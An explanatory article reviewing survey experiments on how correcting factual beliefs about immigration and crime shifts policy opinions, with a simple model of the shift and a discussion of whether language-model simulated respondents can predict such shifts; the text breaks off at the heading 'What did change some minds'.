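# Predicting how a group's moral opinions shift when a factual premise is changed

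## What does it mean to predict a shift rather than an opinion?

Many moral opinions rest partly on beliefs about facts. A person may think her country should admit fewer immigrants in part because she believes immigrants already make up a third of the population. If she learns that the real share is half that, she may or may not change her mind. Predicting a shift in opinion means forecasting how far a group's opinion moves when a factual premise like this one changes, which is a different task from forecasting what the group thinks today. Researchers now give both tasks to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by instructing them to answer surveys as members of the group would.

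Immigration is the standard example because people tend to overestimate how many immigrants there are. The political scientist John Sides reports in Good Authority that Americans in one of his studies put the foreign-born share of the US population at 28 percent when it was actually 12 percent. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal asked 1,193 people living in the United States to estimate this share and four other figures, including the unemployment rate of immigrants and the proportion who cannot speak English. A random half then saw the correct figures next to their own guesses. Afterwards everyone answered the same policy questions, including whether the number of legal immigrants coming each year should go up, go down or stay the same.

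The belief about the immigrant share is a factual premise here, meaning a belief about how the world is on which a moral opinion partly rests. A person's misperception is the gap between her estimate and the true figure. According to theories of inter-group threat, people feel more threatened by a minority the larger they think it is, which is a reason to expect that correcting the misperception will affect their opinions. Grigorieff and colleagues contrast these with a second group of theories, in which people care about what immigrants are like and much less about how many there are. If the second group of theories is right, a person could fully accept the new figure and still want the same policy as before.

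### The information-provision experiment

Economists call this kind of study an information-provision experiment. Researchers tell a randomly chosen part of a sample some fact, tell the rest nothing or something else, and compare the two groups' answers. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys the method's many uses in economics. The method is appealing because researchers can't change the number of immigrants in a country to see how opinion responds, but they can change what people believe the number to be.

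Random assignment is the main reason a difference in opinion can be attributed to the correction. If a researcher instead compared people who already know the true share with people who overestimate it, the two groups would probably also differ in schooling, politics and the news they follow, and any of these could explain a difference in their opinions. Asking the same people before and after a correction does not solve the problem either. Haaland and colleagues note that people who receive no information also revise their estimates when a survey asks them twice, sometimes towards the truth, because they have thought harder about the question or had mistyped their first answer. When chance decides who sees the figure, those who see it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else, including traits that no one measured, and both groups have had the same opportunity to think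 again.

The treatment effect is the difference in average answers between the people who got the information and those who did not. An experiment of this kind usually yields both a belief effect (on what people think is true) and an opinion effect (on what they think is right or should be done). Opinion effects tend to be much smaller. In one study that Haaland and colleagues describe, information about social mobility raised people's estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points, but their average policy preferences hardly changed.

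Since surveys use different answer scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a 0–10 scale have an SD of 2.5 points, an effect of half a point is 0.2 SD.

### A simple model of the shift

A common way to describe what happens in these experiments takes two equations. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, writes them for each person as follows, with the subscripts left out here:

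> Y = τX + U
>
> X = X₀ + α(s − X₀)

In the first equation Y is the opinion, X is the person's belief about the fact, and U is everything else that bears on the opinion. The number τ is the weight of the fact: how many points the opinion moves for each unit of change in the belief. The second equation describes learning. The person starts from a prior belief X₀, sees the figure s, and moves some fraction α of the way towards it. Without the information her opinion would have been τX₀ + U. Subtracting that from her opinion after the information removes U and leaves a product of three factors:

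> opinion shift = weight of the fact in the opinion × share of the gap that people close × (true value − prior belief)

The weight can be large, small or zero, and it can be positive for some people and negative for others. Experiments can estimate it. One study in the review by Haaland and colleagues found that a 10 percentage point rise in the perceived likelihood of a recession lowered people's planned spending growth by 0.13 SD, or 0.013 SD per point.

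Economists call the share of the gap that people close the "learning rate". It is 0 for someone who ignores the figure and 1 for someone who adopts it. Under standard assumptions about rational updating, it equals the weight a person puts on the new figure relative to her earlier estimate, so someone confident in her estimate closes less of the gap. Haaland and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 0.18 for house prices to 0.8 for inflation immediately after people receive the information, and most of them shrink within weeks. In the recession study, the rate fell from 0.32 to 0.13 after two weeks. These estimates mostly concern expectations about the economy, where people can reasonably doubt a forecast, so they may be a poor guide to how people treat a census figure.

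The direction of a person's shift depends on whether their original belief was too high or too low. People who overestimate the immigrant share should revise downwards and people who underestimate it should revise upwards, so a group that contains both can show a small average effect even though many of its members shifted.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Two groups answer on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strongest wish for fewer immigrants. Both have an average opinion of 7.0 and believe that immigrants make up 30 percent of the population, when the true share is 14 percent. When they learn the true share, both groups move their estimates halfway toward it. The fact has a weight of 0.05 scale points per percentage point in group A and no weight in group B.

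| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the correction | 30% | 30% |
| Belief after the correction | 22% | 22% |
| Weight (scale points per percentage point) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Part of the opinion that rests on the belief, before | 1.5 | 0 |
| Part that rests on everything else | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Opinion before | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Opinion after | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Group A's opinion shifts by 0.05 × 0.5 × (14 − 30) = −0.4 points. Group B learns just as much, but its opinion does not shift.

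A shift of 0.4 points is hard to detect. With an SD of 2.5 points, it amounts to 0.16 SD, close to the 0.15 SD that Haaland and colleagues recommend as the smallest effect an experiment should be able to detect reliably. They calculate that this takes at least 700 people in each arm of the experiment. Even then, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.1 SD, so researchers could distinguish the true shift from a forecast of no movement, but could not distinguish between forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 points. The same limit applies to any simulation graded against a single experiment of this size.

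### Where the simple model is too simple

The formula holds for one person at a time, and applying it to group averages can mislead. Balla-Elliott's main point is that people often update a belief least when it matters most to them. A homeowner whose refinancing depends on house prices has already looked them up, so new information barely changes her estimate, while someone with nothing at stake starts from a vague guess and revises it freely. If half the members of group A in the invented example give the fact a weight of 0.10 but close only a fifth of the gap, and the rest give it no weight and close four fifths, the average weight is still 0.05 and the average share of the gap closed is still one half. But the members who give the fact weight now move by 0.32 points and the others don't move, so the group average moves by 0.16 points instead of 0.4. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six published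 experiments with a method that allows for this pattern. The estimated average effect of beliefs was larger than with the usual methods in five of them, and more than twice as large in two.

The model also treats the share of the gap that people close as the same for every figure. Haaland and colleagues warn that people may find a figure less credible when it is very far from what they believed, in which case doubling the misperception would not double the shift. Political loyalty can also weaken the response. Grigorieff and colleagues discuss the literature on motivated reasoning, which predicts that people resist facts that cut against their convictions, so Republicans should respond less than Democrats to favourable information about immigrants. Grigorieff and colleagues also point to a ceiling effect that works the other way, because Democrats already held more positive views and had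 less room to move.

Information may also change more than the one belief it is about. People who learn about inflation also revise their expectations of economic growth, an effect that Haaland and colleagues call cross-learning. In the immigration experiment, the treated half saw five figures at once, so a shift in their opinions would not show how much the population share alone mattered. Answers may also change without any learning. Raising a topic can itself alter them (priming), and some respondents try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers can guard against these effects by asking everyone for an estimate beforehand, which raises the topic in both groups, or by giving the comparison group different information instead of none.

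The three factors are still useful because they separate the reasons a correction might not change an opinion. People may have known the fact already, they may not believe it, or their opinion may never have depended on it. A forecast can predict the total shift correctly even when it is based on the wrong reason.

### Copying answers and modelling reasons

A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey as a described person would. The description, called the persona, is often very thin. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), it is a single instruction giving a gender, an age band, a region of the United States and a level of education. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), the model replies in free text, as if in an interview, and a second model sorts each reply into one of the survey's answer categories.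 Many such answers together give a simulated distribution of opinion for the group.

Researchers simulate an information-provision experiment by adding the correct figure to the language model's instructions and looking at how the answers change. They do not need random assignment because, as *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, they can run the same simulated person with and without the information, whereas a real person either sees it or does not. The difference between the two answers is the simulated effect, which may not match the effect on real people.

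Researchers have mostly tested whether simulations reproduce people's answers, not whether they predict how those answers shift. This is because, as Li and Ji (2026) explain in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, testing a simulated effect requires a real experiment on the same question, and often none exists in the settings where people want to use simulations. Some AI alignment research also aims to reproduce people's answers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) describes distributional pluralism, the aim of making a model's outputs match the distribution of opinions in a population, and notes that such distributions change over time and across contexts.

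A simulator that answers 7.0 for both invented groups has a perfect baseline match, meaning it agrees with real opinions before anyone gives the group any information. But 1.5 of those 7.0 points may depend on the believed share, or none may. The present opinion is a single number, so it cannot determine both the weight a group gives to the believed share and everything else that contributes to its answer. A simulator that copies how often a group gives each answer and one that models why the group gives it can therefore agree completely at the start and make different predictions once the fact changes.

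The weight can't simply be read off from differences within the group. If members who guess a higher share of immigrants also want fewer of them, the slope of that relation need not equal the weight. The causation may run the other way, with people who dislike immigration for other reasons coming to imagine that there is more of it, or something else may cause both. Balla-Elliott's model allows for this by assuming that beliefs are correlated with U, the other influences on opinion, so estimating the weight takes an experiment. The problem is a serious one for immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments that, by Sides's account, found no consistent effect on attitudes. A language model that has learned from its training text that high estimates and restrictive views go together could reproduce that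 correlation accurately and still predict a shift that does not happen.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, argue for testing simulations by changing their premises. They say that plausible output is a poor substitute for what they call reasoning fidelity, and that a simulated person should revise her stance when a key assumption behind it changes. In their view, language models tend to paraphrase the earlier stance instead. They consider the objection that real people are often incoherent, so consistent revision is too much to ask, and reply that they want the simulation to reproduce how people revise their beliefs, contradictions included. A forecast should therefore be scored against how the actual group moves. If the real group B doesn't soften its view after seeing the corrected figure, a simulated group B that does is wrong, even if softening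 seems reasonable.

Their position paper makes a largely conceptual case. Li and Ji offer direct evidence that a model can have one kind of accuracy without the other. Using data from 62 countries, they found only a weak correlation between how realistic a model's answers were and how well it estimated treatment effects.

### Learning a fact and supposing one

So far the changed fact has been a correction. The researcher tells people something true, which can affect their opinions only to the extent that they believe it. A survey can also ask people to suppose that the immigrant share is 14 percent, or 50 percent, and to say what the policy should be in that case. This is a counterfactual premise, which respondents need not believe. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes a familiar view of supposing as provisional belief revision, in which people treat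 something as true for the time being and adjust their other opinions to fit.

Supposing a proposition and learning it can lead to opposite conclusions. Bonanno (2026), in *Supposing and learning*, takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. I believe that Private Jones is a coward, that the general sends only brave men into battle, and that the general is a better judge of character than I am. If I suppose that Jones goes into battle, I keep my belief that he is a coward and conclude that he would run away. If I learn that the general has sent him, I conclude that I was wrong about Jones and that he will stand his ground. Bonanno attributes the difference to the need for an explanation. A supposition doesn't need one, so my other beliefs can stay as they are, but surprising news makes me ask which of them was mistaken. Similarly, a person who learns that the immigrant share is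 half what she thought may start to doubt her newspapers, or may decide that the official statistics miss a lot of people, but supposing the same figure gives her no reason to do either.

In terms of the three factors, a respondent who supposes a figure accepts it for the sake of argument, so the whole gap closes. Group A would then move from 7.0 to 6.2, twice as far as the correction moved it. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2012), cited by Bonanno, gives some evidence against this prediction. Supposing that one event had happened changed people's judgment of how likely another was by less than learning that the first had happened. That finding concerns probabilities and may not carry over to moral opinions, but it is a reason not to infer the effect of a correction from the effect of a supposition.

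Counterfactual premises are practical because they need not be true. An honest researcher can report only one immigrant share, the correct one, but can ask respondents to suppose several. If group A takes each figure at face value, it gives 6.0 for a share of 10 percent and 8.0 for a share of 50 percent, and the weight of 0.05 can be calculated directly from these two answers. Haaland and colleagues warn that people may find such hypothetical questions hard or put less effort into them, and that changing one detail can also change what people assume about others. For example, describing an immigrant as keen to find work may also suggest that he will fit in culturally.

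The difference between correcting a figure and supposing one is easy to lose in a simulation, because both appear as sentences in the instructions. A language model told that the immigrant share is 14 percent may accept the figure fully, as a person does when supposing it, while the real group doubts it and moves its estimate only halfway there. In the invented example, the simulation would then predict a shift of 0.8 points when the true shift is 0.4, even if it had the weight exactly right.

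## How do opinions on immigration move when the figures are corrected?

In the earliest experiments, researchers told people only how many immigrants there are. Sides and Jack Citrin reported one in 2007 that had limited effects on attitudes, according to *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, 2020), the published version of the immigration study described above. Later researchers added facts about what immigrants are like, such as how many are unemployed, and some of those experiments shifted attitudes more.

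Most effects below are in standard deviations (SD). Unless otherwise noted, a positive number means people who got the information gave answers friendlier to immigrants.

### Correcting the number alone

Hopkins and colleagues ran their seven experiments over 11 years. Sides explains in Good Authority that the samples were nationally representative. Participants overestimated both the foreign-born share and the share living in the country without authorization.

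In one experiment, researchers asked people to estimate the immigrant share of the population before and after giving them the correct figure. According to Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the correct share and by 11 points among people whose own estimate the researchers explicitly corrected. But people's views on the consequences of immigration, and on whether there should be more or less of it, did not change consistently.

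Grigorieff and colleagues found much the same in a larger set of countries. They analysed an experiment that the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, included in its Transatlantic Trends Survey in 2010 and 2014. The survey covered the United States and twelve other countries, mostly in Europe. Interviewers told a random subset of respondents the true proportion of immigrants in their country, then asked everyone whether there were too many. Those told the figure were less likely to say there were, by 0.33 SD in the United States and 0.24 SD elsewhere. They were not significantly less worried about immigration, and their views did not change on policy towards permanent residence, legal status for undocumented immigrants or the admission of refugees.

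It is debatable whether "there are too many immigrants" is a belief or an opinion. Grigorieff and colleagues treat it as a belief directly targeted by the information, and take the change in it as proof that the correction worked. But the statement also contains a judgment about how many immigrants would be acceptable, so the change shows that people can revise a judgment about immigration without changing their policy preferences.

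The evidence that correcting the figures doesn't change policy opinions is stronger outside the United States. More than 6,500 people answered each policy question in the other countries, enough to rule out an average shift much larger than 0.1 SD in either direction. Only about 900 Americans answered each one, and on the question about legal status, a shift of 0.3 SD is still within the margin of error. The seven experiments by Hopkins and colleagues make the American result more convincing.

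*Immigration and Redistribution*, by the economists Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, describes a related experiment in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who believe that many immigrants live on public money may want the state to redistribute less. Griaznova, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Between Numbers and Perceptions*, report that people in this experiment were reluctant to change their preferences for redistribution or their attitudes to migrants after a correction. The experiment also included information about where immigrants come from, and Dylong and Uebelmesser (2022), in *Biased Beliefs about Immigration and Economic Concerns*, describe the effects of both kinds of information as null.

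### Adding what immigrants are like

Grigorieff and colleagues suspected that the immigrant share of the population was the wrong fact to correct. They chose four other statistics that bear on what Americans say they want, which is for immigrants to have jobs, speak English and be in the country legally. On average, participants guessed that 35 percent of the population were immigrants, when the true figure was 13 percent, and that 24 percent of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was around 6 percent.

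They ran the experiment twice in 2016, first on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then with a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and region. They surveyed the MTurk participants again four weeks later.

| Outcome (effect in SD) | Matched US sample | MTurk | MTurk, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on the five topics (index) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
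| Disagrees that there are too many legal immigrants | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Immigrants have brought more advantages than disadvantages | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Wants more legal immigration | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Five policy questions (index) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Donation to a pro-immigrant charity | 0.07 | 0.22 | – |

The information clearly changed what people thought immigrants were like, and it made their general view of immigrants somewhat more favourable. Of the five policy questions, the one about the number of legal immigrants showed the largest shift. Answers to it moved by 0.13 SD in the matched sample, about a quarter of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, though the evidence for this shift is weaker after adjusting for the number of questions asked. Views on deportation and on legal status for undocumented immigrants did not change significantly in either experiment.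 The researchers had expected this, because undocumented immigrants don't fit the image of a "deserving" immigrant that the statistics might support.

The experiments also measured behaviour. About 11 percent of the untreated group in each experiment signed a real petition on the White House website for more green cards, and the information did not raise that proportion. Participants could also promise part of a possible $10 prize to the charity. MTurk participants who had seen the statistics promised 36 percent more than those who had not, but in the matched sample the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

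The corrected beliefs were still in place four weeks later, when the treated MTurk participants put the immigrant share at 15 percent on average, down from about 21 percent before the correction. They had closed around three quarters of the average gap, a larger share than people typically close with economic forecasts. Participants revised their estimates roughly in proportion to their initial error. The effects on policy opinions didn't fade over the four weeks either, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that these effects grew.

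#### Republicans moved and Democrats did not

The average effect on policy views is small, but it differs by party. Pooling the two experiments, Grigorieff and colleagues estimate effects on the policy index of about 0.16 SD for Republicans, 0.24 SD for people who identified with neither party and −0.05 SD for Democrats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans also changed their beliefs about the five topics about twice as much as Democrats did (0.43 SD against 0.22 SD). In a shorter article on the same experiments, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal add that the policy shift came only from questions about legal immigrants.

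This is the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts, and it fits the ceiling effect. People who said beforehand that they worried about immigration also tended to respond more strongly. Loyalty did not prevent a correction here, though it might interfere with one in other cases.

Grigorieff and colleagues conclude that the facts about immigrants' characteristics caused the shift in opinion, because information about immigrants' share of the population alone had failed to change policy views in other experiments. But their participants saw all five figures at once, and the share-only experiments used different samples, years and questions. Five facts may persuade more than one, whatever they are about. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that shows different facts to different people within a single sample.

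### Two facts that do not add up

Two German studies gave people the correct figures. The first, *The Role of Information Provision for Attitudes Towards Immigration* (Bareinz and Uebelmesser, 2020), surveyed 1,000 people by telephone in Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany. One group heard the share of foreigners in the population (5 percent), another heard the unemployment rate among foreigners (15 percent), a third heard both, and a control group heard neither. On average, people had overestimated the share of foreigners by about 5 percentage points and their unemployment rate by about 35.

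Hearing only the immigrant share had no effect. Hearing both the share and the unemployment rate reduced people's concern that immigrants are a burden on the welfare state by 0.23 SD. It also seemed to reduce concern about jobs (0.15 SD) and increase support for immigration (0.14 SD), but those two results are only marginally significant. Hearing only the unemployment rate reduced welfare concerns by 0.12 SD, which could be due to chance. Bareinz and Uebelmesser also estimated how much each belief affects opinions. Each percentage point added to people's estimate of the unemployment rate made their welfare concerns and policy views about 0.02 SD more negative. They found no such link for beliefs about the share, but the information changed those beliefs so little that a link would have been hard to detect.

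Dylong and Uebelmesser repeated the design online with a sample representative of Germany as a whole, where the true share was 13 percent and the unemployment rate of immigrants was 15 percent. This experiment and a second one had 8,199 participants in total. Two questions, answered on scales from 0 to 10, asked whether immigrants receive more in benefits than they pay in taxes and whether they take jobs away or create them. Another question asked whether the number of immigrants coming to Germany each year should rise or fall. In the table, the number after the slash is the effect among the roughly half of participants who had overestimated both figures.

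| Information | Welfare concerns eased by | Job concerns eased by | Support for immigration rose by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of immigrants | 0.11 / 0.19 SD | 0.06 / 0.09 SD | 0.08 / 0.17 SD |
| Unemployment rate | 0.14 / 0.21 SD | 0.05 / 0.07 SD | 0.05 / 0.12 SD |
| Both | 0.11 / 0.21 SD | 0.00 / 0.00 SD | 0.04 / 0.10 SD |

Each fact alone slightly reduced concerns about jobs, but the two together had no effect. Dylong and Uebelmesser explain this by the facts' offsetting implications. A smaller immigrant population means fewer competitors for jobs, but if more of those immigrants are employed, each is more of a competitor.

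The researchers had registered the prediction in advance, along with an alternative in which both facts would ease concern about jobs. Their explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results in the table. If news of higher employment made immigrants look like stronger competitors, people who heard only the unemployment rate should have become more worried about jobs, but they became slightly less worried. Cross-learning may be part of the answer, since people who heard only the share went on to estimate the unemployment rate more accurately, and the reverse also held. Although no one has tested this, someone who learns that she was too pessimistic about one figure may conclude that she has been too pessimistic in general, and only think through the competition for jobs when she sees both figures together.

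Dylong and Uebelmesser's second experiment shows the same pattern. They told people the share of immigrants and also that 66 percent of immigrants to Germany in 2019 had come from another European country. The median guess was about 20 percent. After the correction, the median estimate of the European share rose by about 45 points. Welfare concerns eased by 0.14 SD, job concerns did not change, and support for immigration rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD.

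In the German national sample, telling people only the immigrant share did make them slightly more supportive of immigration, by 0.08 SD on average and by 0.17 SD among those who had overestimated both figures. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group would usually miss an effect of 0.08 SD, so some of the earlier null results may reflect small effects rather than none. The Transatlantic Trends data limit how large those effects can be outside the United States.

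The effects were less durable than in the American study. Dylong and Uebelmesser surveyed half of the second wave again after five to eight weeks and found no robust effects in the sample as a whole. Among people who had started with exaggerated beliefs, those told the unemployment rate still had lower welfare concerns, whether or not they had also been told the share. Their job concerns and policy views showed no lasting change.

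### Italy, where the correlation misleads

For a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Griaznova and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in Italy in November and December 2024. Participants estimated how many of every 100 children born in the previous year had at least one foreign parent. The correct answer was 21, and 83 percent of participants guessed too high, by 33 points on average. One group then learned the correct share and whether their guess had been too high or too low, while a control group received no information. Everyone rated eight statements on a scale from 1 to 10.

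People who guessed a higher share were more hostile to immigrants. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 0.02 points more agreement with negative statements in the control group, and between 0.01 and 0.02 points more across the whole sample. If the belief caused the hostility, correcting an overestimate of 33 percentage points should reduce that agreement by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points.

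That did not happen on four of the five negative statements, so a forecast based on the correlation would have been wrong for them. People who learned that the share was lower than they had thought agreed about as much as the control group that foreigners are a burden on public finances (a difference of +0.06 points) and that immigrants' children spread crime (+0.08) or will take jobs from Italians (+0.01). Their agreement that foreigners threaten Italian culture was 0.15 points higher, which is within the margin of error. With a margin of roughly 0.3 points either way, the data rule out a fall of 0.7 and make one of 0.3 unlikely.

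The exception was the statement most directly related to the corrected figure, that "there will be no more children of Italians in the next 50 years". Agreement with it fell by 0.29 points, or about 0.11 SD. This would be expected if people apply a corrected figure only to claims that follow directly from it. But Griaznova and colleagues made 48 such comparisons, and two or three would look significant by chance, so the result needs to be replicated.

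Some of their other findings are less convincing. The 67 people who had guessed too low became more favourable to easier citizenship for immigrants' children, by 0.72 points, when they learned that there were more such children than they had thought. Griaznova and colleagues discuss this as a possible backlash against the information. But the 65 people who had guessed correctly also differed from the control group, scoring 1.16 points higher on agreement that immigrants' children contribute to crime. Correcting a wrong belief can't explain that difference, because their guesses were already right. Both groups are very small, and Griaznova and colleagues compare them with the whole control group, most of whom had guessed too high. The differences may be due to chance or to the kind of person who guesses low or correctly.

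Another group learned that the share of such children had risen by 15 percentage points over 25 years, and their opinions barely changed. Griaznova and colleagues suggest that this is because people already had a fairly accurate idea of the trend. The average guess was close, but only 47 of the 667 people in the group came within 2 points of the right answer. The rest had guessed too high or too low in similar numbers, and neither set changed its views.

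### Accepting the figure and keeping the opinion

People can believe a corrected figure about immigrants and still keep their policy opinions by reinterpreting what the figure means, as Jørgensen and Osmundsen found in Denmark. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (2024), a US working paper on immigrants' use of welfare, describes a more specific form of this response, in which people changed the standard they applied to the figure.

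Suppose a man believes that 40 percent of immigrants receive welfare, and he objects to immigration because he thinks anything above 30 percent is too much. He then learns that the true figure is 20 percent. If he keeps his limit of 30 percent, his objection no longer applies. If he lowers it to 10 percent, he can fully accept the new figure and still object as strongly as before.

The US working paper links this to research on motivated reasoning, which holds that people reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a reasonable justification. People can more easily revise their judgment of how much welfare use is too much than dispute an official statistic.

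This makes it hard to infer people's reasons from their answers. The man in the example has a large belief effect and no opinion effect, but so does a woman who learns the same figure and never cared about welfare. Researchers who ask only for the estimate and the policy opinion cannot tell these two people apart. They also need to ask how people interpret the figure, for example whether they consider it high or low, and to ask this both of people who received the correction and of people who did not. The man might change his mind if someone held him to his original limit, but that would make no difference to the woman.

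Changing standards can't fully explain the small effects on policy views. If everyone in the Transatlantic Trends Survey had lowered their idea of an acceptable number in step with the corrected share, as many people as before would have said there were too many immigrants, but far fewer did. Some people must have kept at least part of their old standard, and their policy views still changed little.

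### Which facts, questions and people go with larger shifts

Opinions tend to shift more when people learn what immigrants do than when they learn how many there are. This is clearest for welfare concerns in Thuringia, but in the national German sample the two kinds of fact had similar effects. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* names a single exception to the general finding of muted effects, a 2020 study by Haaland and Roth. As Dylong and Uebelmesser describe it, that study gave Americans research evidence on how immigration had affected the labour market. People given such evidence don't have to work out the effect on wages and jobs from a population figure.

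The choice of question matters at least as much. Shifts are largest on statements that restate the fact or directly judge it, smaller on general views of immigrants, and smaller still on most policies. The table gives the range of average effects, in SD, measured right after people received the information in the American, German and cross-country experiments. The right-hand column covers experiments in which people learned the share of immigrants and at least one other fact.

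| Question | Share of immigrants alone | Share with other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Are there too many immigrants? | 0.24 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| Do immigrants burden the welfare state? | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Do immigrants take jobs? | −0.03 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| How many immigrants should come? | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Other immigration policies | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

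People with larger misperceptions usually shift further, but only up to a point. Dylong and Uebelmesser found that the effect on welfare concerns was small among people who had underestimated the figures, grew with the size of the overestimate, and then levelled off or declined among those furthest from the truth. The American MTurk participants, however, kept revising their beliefs in proportion to their error. These results do not conflict, because they come from different countries and measure different things. They suggest that a simulation should not extrapolate opinion shifts linearly from moderately mistaken people to very mistaken ones.

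A simulated group would have to reproduce several of these features together. Its estimate of the immigrant share should fall by roughly 5 to 11 points after a correction, as estimates did in the American and German samples, while its policy views should move by 0 to about 0.15 SD. Its concern about jobs should ease slightly when it learns either of the two German facts, but stay the same when it learns both. After a month or two, much of the new belief should remain, and the effects on opinion should vary by group and question.

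Matching the average policy effect is a weak test, because a forecast of no change would miss most of the policy effects in the table by 0.1 SD or less. The differences between groups are more informative. In the five-fact experiment, Republicans moved by 0.16 SD on the policy index, while Democrats, if they moved at all, moved slightly in the opposite direction. A simulation that moved every American by 0.06 SD would get the average about right but be wrong about both parties.

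## How do opinions on crime and punishment move when the facts are corrected?

In most years, most Americans think crime is rising, even when it is falling. In Gallup's regular poll on crime, 64 percent of Americans said in October 2024 that there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, although the FBI recorded falls of 4.5 percent in violent crime and about 15 percent in murders that year. According to the think tank AEI's *The Smart on Crime Agenda*, homicide jumped by 28.9 percent in 2020 and fell in 2023 and 2024, with signs of a further decline in 2025.

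People do notice real changes in crime. Landry (2018), in *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, found that the share of Americans who think crime is rising goes up and down with the murder rate (a correlation of 0.64). They seem to exaggerate by a fairly steady amount. Gadd (2017), in *Criminality is down in Denmark*, reported a similar misperception in Denmark, where break-ins had fallen over five years while the public thought they were rising. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *The Danes' perception of crime in society* (2017) compared public beliefs with victim surveys as well as reported crime, which matters because victims do not report every crime to the police.

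Many advocates of shorter prison sentences hope that people would want less punishment if they knew crime had fallen. People who think crime is rising hold harsher views, but as with immigration, the belief may not be causing the opinion.

### Telling people that crime has fallen

The most encouraging result for this idea, and one of the oldest, comes from a 1998 experiment reported in Gilens (2001), *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*. Some respondents learned that the US crime rate had fallen for seven years in a row and was at its lowest since 1974. They were significantly less supportive of spending more on prisons than respondents who weren't told this. The experiment had about 400 participants and a single outcome question. With so few people, only a fairly large difference reaches statistical significance, so the estimate may well exaggerate the true effect.

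Landry tried a similar correction in April 2018 with 1,212 people on MTurk. Some saw a graph of violent crime falling between 1980 and 2016. Others saw only 2014 to 2016, when violent crime rose slightly, on an axis that made the rise look steep. A control group saw a graph of fish catches in New York State. Everyone then answered five questions about punishment, including one on the death penalty.

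Both crime graphs changed what people believed about crime, but neither had a significant effect on any of the five opinions. Support for the death penalty, measured on a four-point scale, was 0.08 points higher among those who saw the graph of falling crime than in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Landry's data also show that a forecast based on the correlation would have done badly. In the comparison between the control group and those who saw the falling graph, support for the death penalty was 0.34 points higher among people who wrongly thought crime had risen since 1980 than among everyone else. If the mistaken belief accounted for that whole gap, a fully effective correction would have closed it. Instead, support among the misinformed was 0.12 points higher with the correction than without it, with a margin of error of about 0.19 points. A fall of 0.34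 points is well outside that range. MTurk participants are younger and more liberal than the public, and only 18 percent of this sample were Republicans, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Republicans respond.

*The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) supports the same point with a larger set of experiments and more representative samples. It reports six experiments with more than 11,000 people. In the first three, participants read either a short report about a European football match or FBI figures showing that the homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015. They later said whether the rate had been higher or lower in 2015 than in 2000.

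| Experiment | Participants | Correct without the figures | Increase with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MTurk) | 1,571 | 44% | 46 points |
| 2 (quotas for age, race and gender) | 1,942 | 18% | 55 points |
| 3 (quotas for age, race and gender) | 4,242 | 23% | 42 points |

These effects on beliefs are very large. Insincere answers do not seem to explain the original misperception, since paying people 25 cents for a correct answer reduced it by only about 5 points. The figures raised accuracy less, by 27.5 points, when they appeared in a news story about a particular crime. *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* reports the same weaker effect, which may help explain why the misperception persists even though the statistics are public.

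Esberg and colleagues found almost no effect on opinions about the death penalty, mandatory minimum sentences, trying juveniles as adults, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes and several other matters. The only notable shift was in the first experiment, where the share of people planning to buy a gun fell, but this did not recur in the next two. These results are limited because an 11 percent fall in homicide over 15 years is modest, so a person can correctly report its direction and reasonably think that it makes little difference to sentencing.

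It is unclear why Gilens found an effect. His respondents heard about a longer and more striking decline, and support for prison spending may depend more directly on the amount of crime than support for the death penalty does. Esberg and colleagues asked about prison spending in their fourth experiment, which had 1,098 participants. Some read a statement by a well-known senator from their own party who opposed tough criminal justice measures, either alone or with the crime figures. Both versions seemed to shift views on prison spending, but neither shift was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The crime figures alone had no significant effect.

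#### What did change some minds

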